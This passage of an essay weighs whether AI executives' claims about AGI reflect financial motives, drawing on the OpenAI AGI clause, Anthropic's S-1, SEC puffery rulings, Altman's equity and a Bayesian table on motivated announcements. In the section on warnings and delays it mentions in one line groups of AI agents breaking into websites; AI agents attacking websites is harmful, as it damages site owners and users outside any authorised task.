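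This history doesn't fit the simple version of the investment argument very well. While the clause was in force, declaring AGI would have deprived OpenAI's largest backer of some of what it had paid for, so a declaration could have frightened investors as well as attracted them. A declaration would also have freed OpenAI from expensive obligations, so the company had strong reasons both to make one and to avoid it. OpenAI never declared AGI while a declaration had legal force.

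Brockman said "we're there" four months after the clause ended. To its credit, OpenAI may have held back earlier because its models weren't good enough. But a formal declaration would also have needed approval from a panel of experts, and Brockman's remark didn't. Whatever his reasons, the claim carried little risk when he made it, because OpenAI would owe nobody anything if it was false. A declaration to the panel in 2025 would have been stronger evidence, since OpenAI would have risked a public refusal.

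### What the companies tell shareholders

American law makes companies and their directors liable for important false statements in a share offering, so an S-1, the form that registers the offering, is a good place to see what a company will say when a mistake could be expensive. It does not prove that the statements are true, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

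Anthropic wrote there that it aims to "bring forth an age of miracles", and Nolan also found a reference to "existential risks to society". The first phrase is at least as strong as anything Brockman said, but it describes an aim with no date, so nobody could sue the company for failing to achieve it by 2028. Further on, Anthropic warned that its costs would rise and that it expected to keep losing money.

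Fortune had already reported on a leaked draft in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026), with a headline that mentioned "a fear that AI could end humanity" alongside the company's finances. Mowshowitz, who has long worried about that danger, found by contrast that Anthropic played it down "quite a lot" in the final version, mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

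Anthropic's lawyers and bankers did not use fear of AI to sell shares, perhaps because they thought ordinary investors would rather buy into a fast-growing software business. But the 94 or so pages of risks are not much evidence that the company's warnings are sincere, because a company is harder to sue over a danger it has listed.

When OpenAI filed for a listing in June, Business Today gave more attention to the company's public message than to its accounts. Its article *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) describes a long post that Altman published with the announcement, in which he argued that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a few companies or governments. That message is attractive for a company that wants the public to buy both its products and its shares.

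In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for misleading clients about their use of AI. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in its predictions when it did not. Investigators could check that claim by looking at what the firm's software did, but they could not check "Welcome to the AGI era" the same way. American courts also tend to treat vague boasts as "puffery", which no reasonable investor would rely on. An executive who wants to excite people without getting into legal trouble therefore has a good reason to leave AGI undefined.

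### People with the same interests disagree

Colleagues at the same company have said different things about AGI, which we would not expect if the need for money determined what they said. At DeepMind, Kay and Reed, who had worked on Gato with de Freitas, were far more cautious than he was, and so was Shanahan. At OpenAI, Altman has both called AGI very close and played down the term.

Altman is also an awkward case for the critics because he holds no direct equity in OpenAI. He told Vanity Fair that his exposure is a "tiny, tiny sliver", through an old investment in the start-up fund Y Combinator. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he now considers holding no direct equity a mistake because it made people trust him less. Asked whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true". He also mentioned having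 the most interesting job in the world and leaving a mark on the world.

An executive can want a company to succeed for any of these reasons. Altman still has to raise money for OpenAI, and he would have little lasting influence if the company ran out of it. His lack of shares rules out only the simplest version of the argument, that he talks up AGI to make himself rich.

Anthropic has tried to limit investors' influence through its voting rules. Its seven founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The company also has a legal duty to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. The founders can therefore ignore a fall in the share price more easily than most executives can, but not entirely, because the company may need to sell more shares to pay for computing power.

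Belief in imminent AGI can also come before a financial interest in it. A researcher who thinks AGI is ten years away has a good reason to found an AI company, join one or buy its shares, while a colleague who expects it in 2100 may prefer to stay at a university. Company staff would then be more optimistic than outsiders even if nobody had changed their opinion for money. Goertzel and his colleagues championed AGI when doing so was more likely to damage a career than to attract investors.

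Outsiders generally expect AGI later than company leaders do. The experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel give dates around 2050, while company leaders often talk about a few years. Self-selection and financial bias would each produce this gap, so the gap alone doesn't show which is responsible. But some prominent academics are closer to the companies' view. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, both worked with Chan and colleagues on a paper arguing that full automation of AI research should be taken seriously. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic also worked on it, so the paper isn't independent of the industry, but it is hard to see what either man would gain financially from agreeing with them.

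Critics have interests too. Hanna and Bender recommend their book, *The AI Con*, at the end of their essay, and Marcus has built a large readership by doubting the industry. But people's interests are not a reason to reject their arguments, whichever side they are on.

### Warnings, delays and what they cost

On 11 September 2026, eight days after Brockman's briefing, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment". Groups of AI agents had been breaking into websites. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had just resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

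If Brockman's remark was meant to prepare the market for a listing, it was badly timed. Altman's explanation for waiting isn't the only possible one. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, and that a leading consideration was the listing of Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose shares jumped and then quickly tumbled. Markets were still unsettled in September. OpenAI may have had both reasons to wait and chosen to give the more principled one in public.

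That month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. This is better evidence against the simple version of the argument than any speech, because a company that cared only about exciting investors would have released the model and called it another step into the AGI era. However, OpenAI's loss was limited, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It may also have feared the scandal that an unsafe model would cause.

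Amodei went further in public on 12 September, writing that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models. He also promised to give independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, like that of employees, which invited the kind of outside control that companies usually resist. But Mowshowitz points out that, according to the S-1, Anthropic will not slow down by itself. Giving evaluators access is a real commitment, but slowing down would be a greater sacrifice, and Anthropic made that depend on its competitors.

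Some critics argue that warnings about AI are also advertisements, because a company that warns its product might end humanity is also telling customers and investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Garfinkle considers the safety fears "deeply valid", but she wonders whether executives find it easier to discuss a future apocalypse than present problems.

The argument that warnings about AGI also attract investment is probably partly right. A warning about superintelligence may well impress investors more than a report on how often a chatbot invents legal cases. But the argument can easily become impossible to refute, because if both promises and warnings are treated as ways to sell shares, nothing executives say could count against it. What people give up is more informative than what they say. Coxon's resignation is strong evidence of sincere alarm, OpenAI's shelving of a model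 is moderately good evidence that it took its tests seriously, and a blog post calling on everybody to slow down is weak evidence until somebody slows down.

### Why disbelief doesn't follow

Suppose that someone who is raising money would announce AGI 90% of the time if it had arrived and 60% of the time if it hadn't. A person with nothing to gain might announce it 60% of the time if it had arrived, but only 10% if it hadn't. A listener who starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance that AGI has arrived should respond to the two of them very differently:

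| Who announces AGI | How much the odds rise | New chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Person raising money | 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 times | 27% |
| Person with nothing to gain | 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 times | 60% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a financial motive can weaken an announcement of AGI as evidence. If the fundraiser would announce AGI whether or not it had arrived, the listener learns nothing and the chance stays at 20%. The announcement would lower that chance only if fundraisers were more inclined to make it when it was false, and a need for money gives them no reason to be.

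It is therefore reasonable to set aside an announcement from someone who stands to gain from it and look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting them. Drug regulators routinely assume that a company wants its drug approved, so they ask for a controlled trial, which often shows that the drug works.

Money can still influence which evidence the public sees. A company chooses which results to publish and when, so there is good reason to prefer tests run by outsiders.

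The motive behind a claim matters little when there is a good way to check it, as there was for Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading. The date could look convenient, although the announcement came too late to raise the price of the shares Anthropic had already sold. The proof-checking programs would have rejected a faulty proof whoever stood to gain from it. Nobody has a comparable way to check Brockman's claim that "we're there", so his listeners have much more reason to ask what OpenAI wanted from them.
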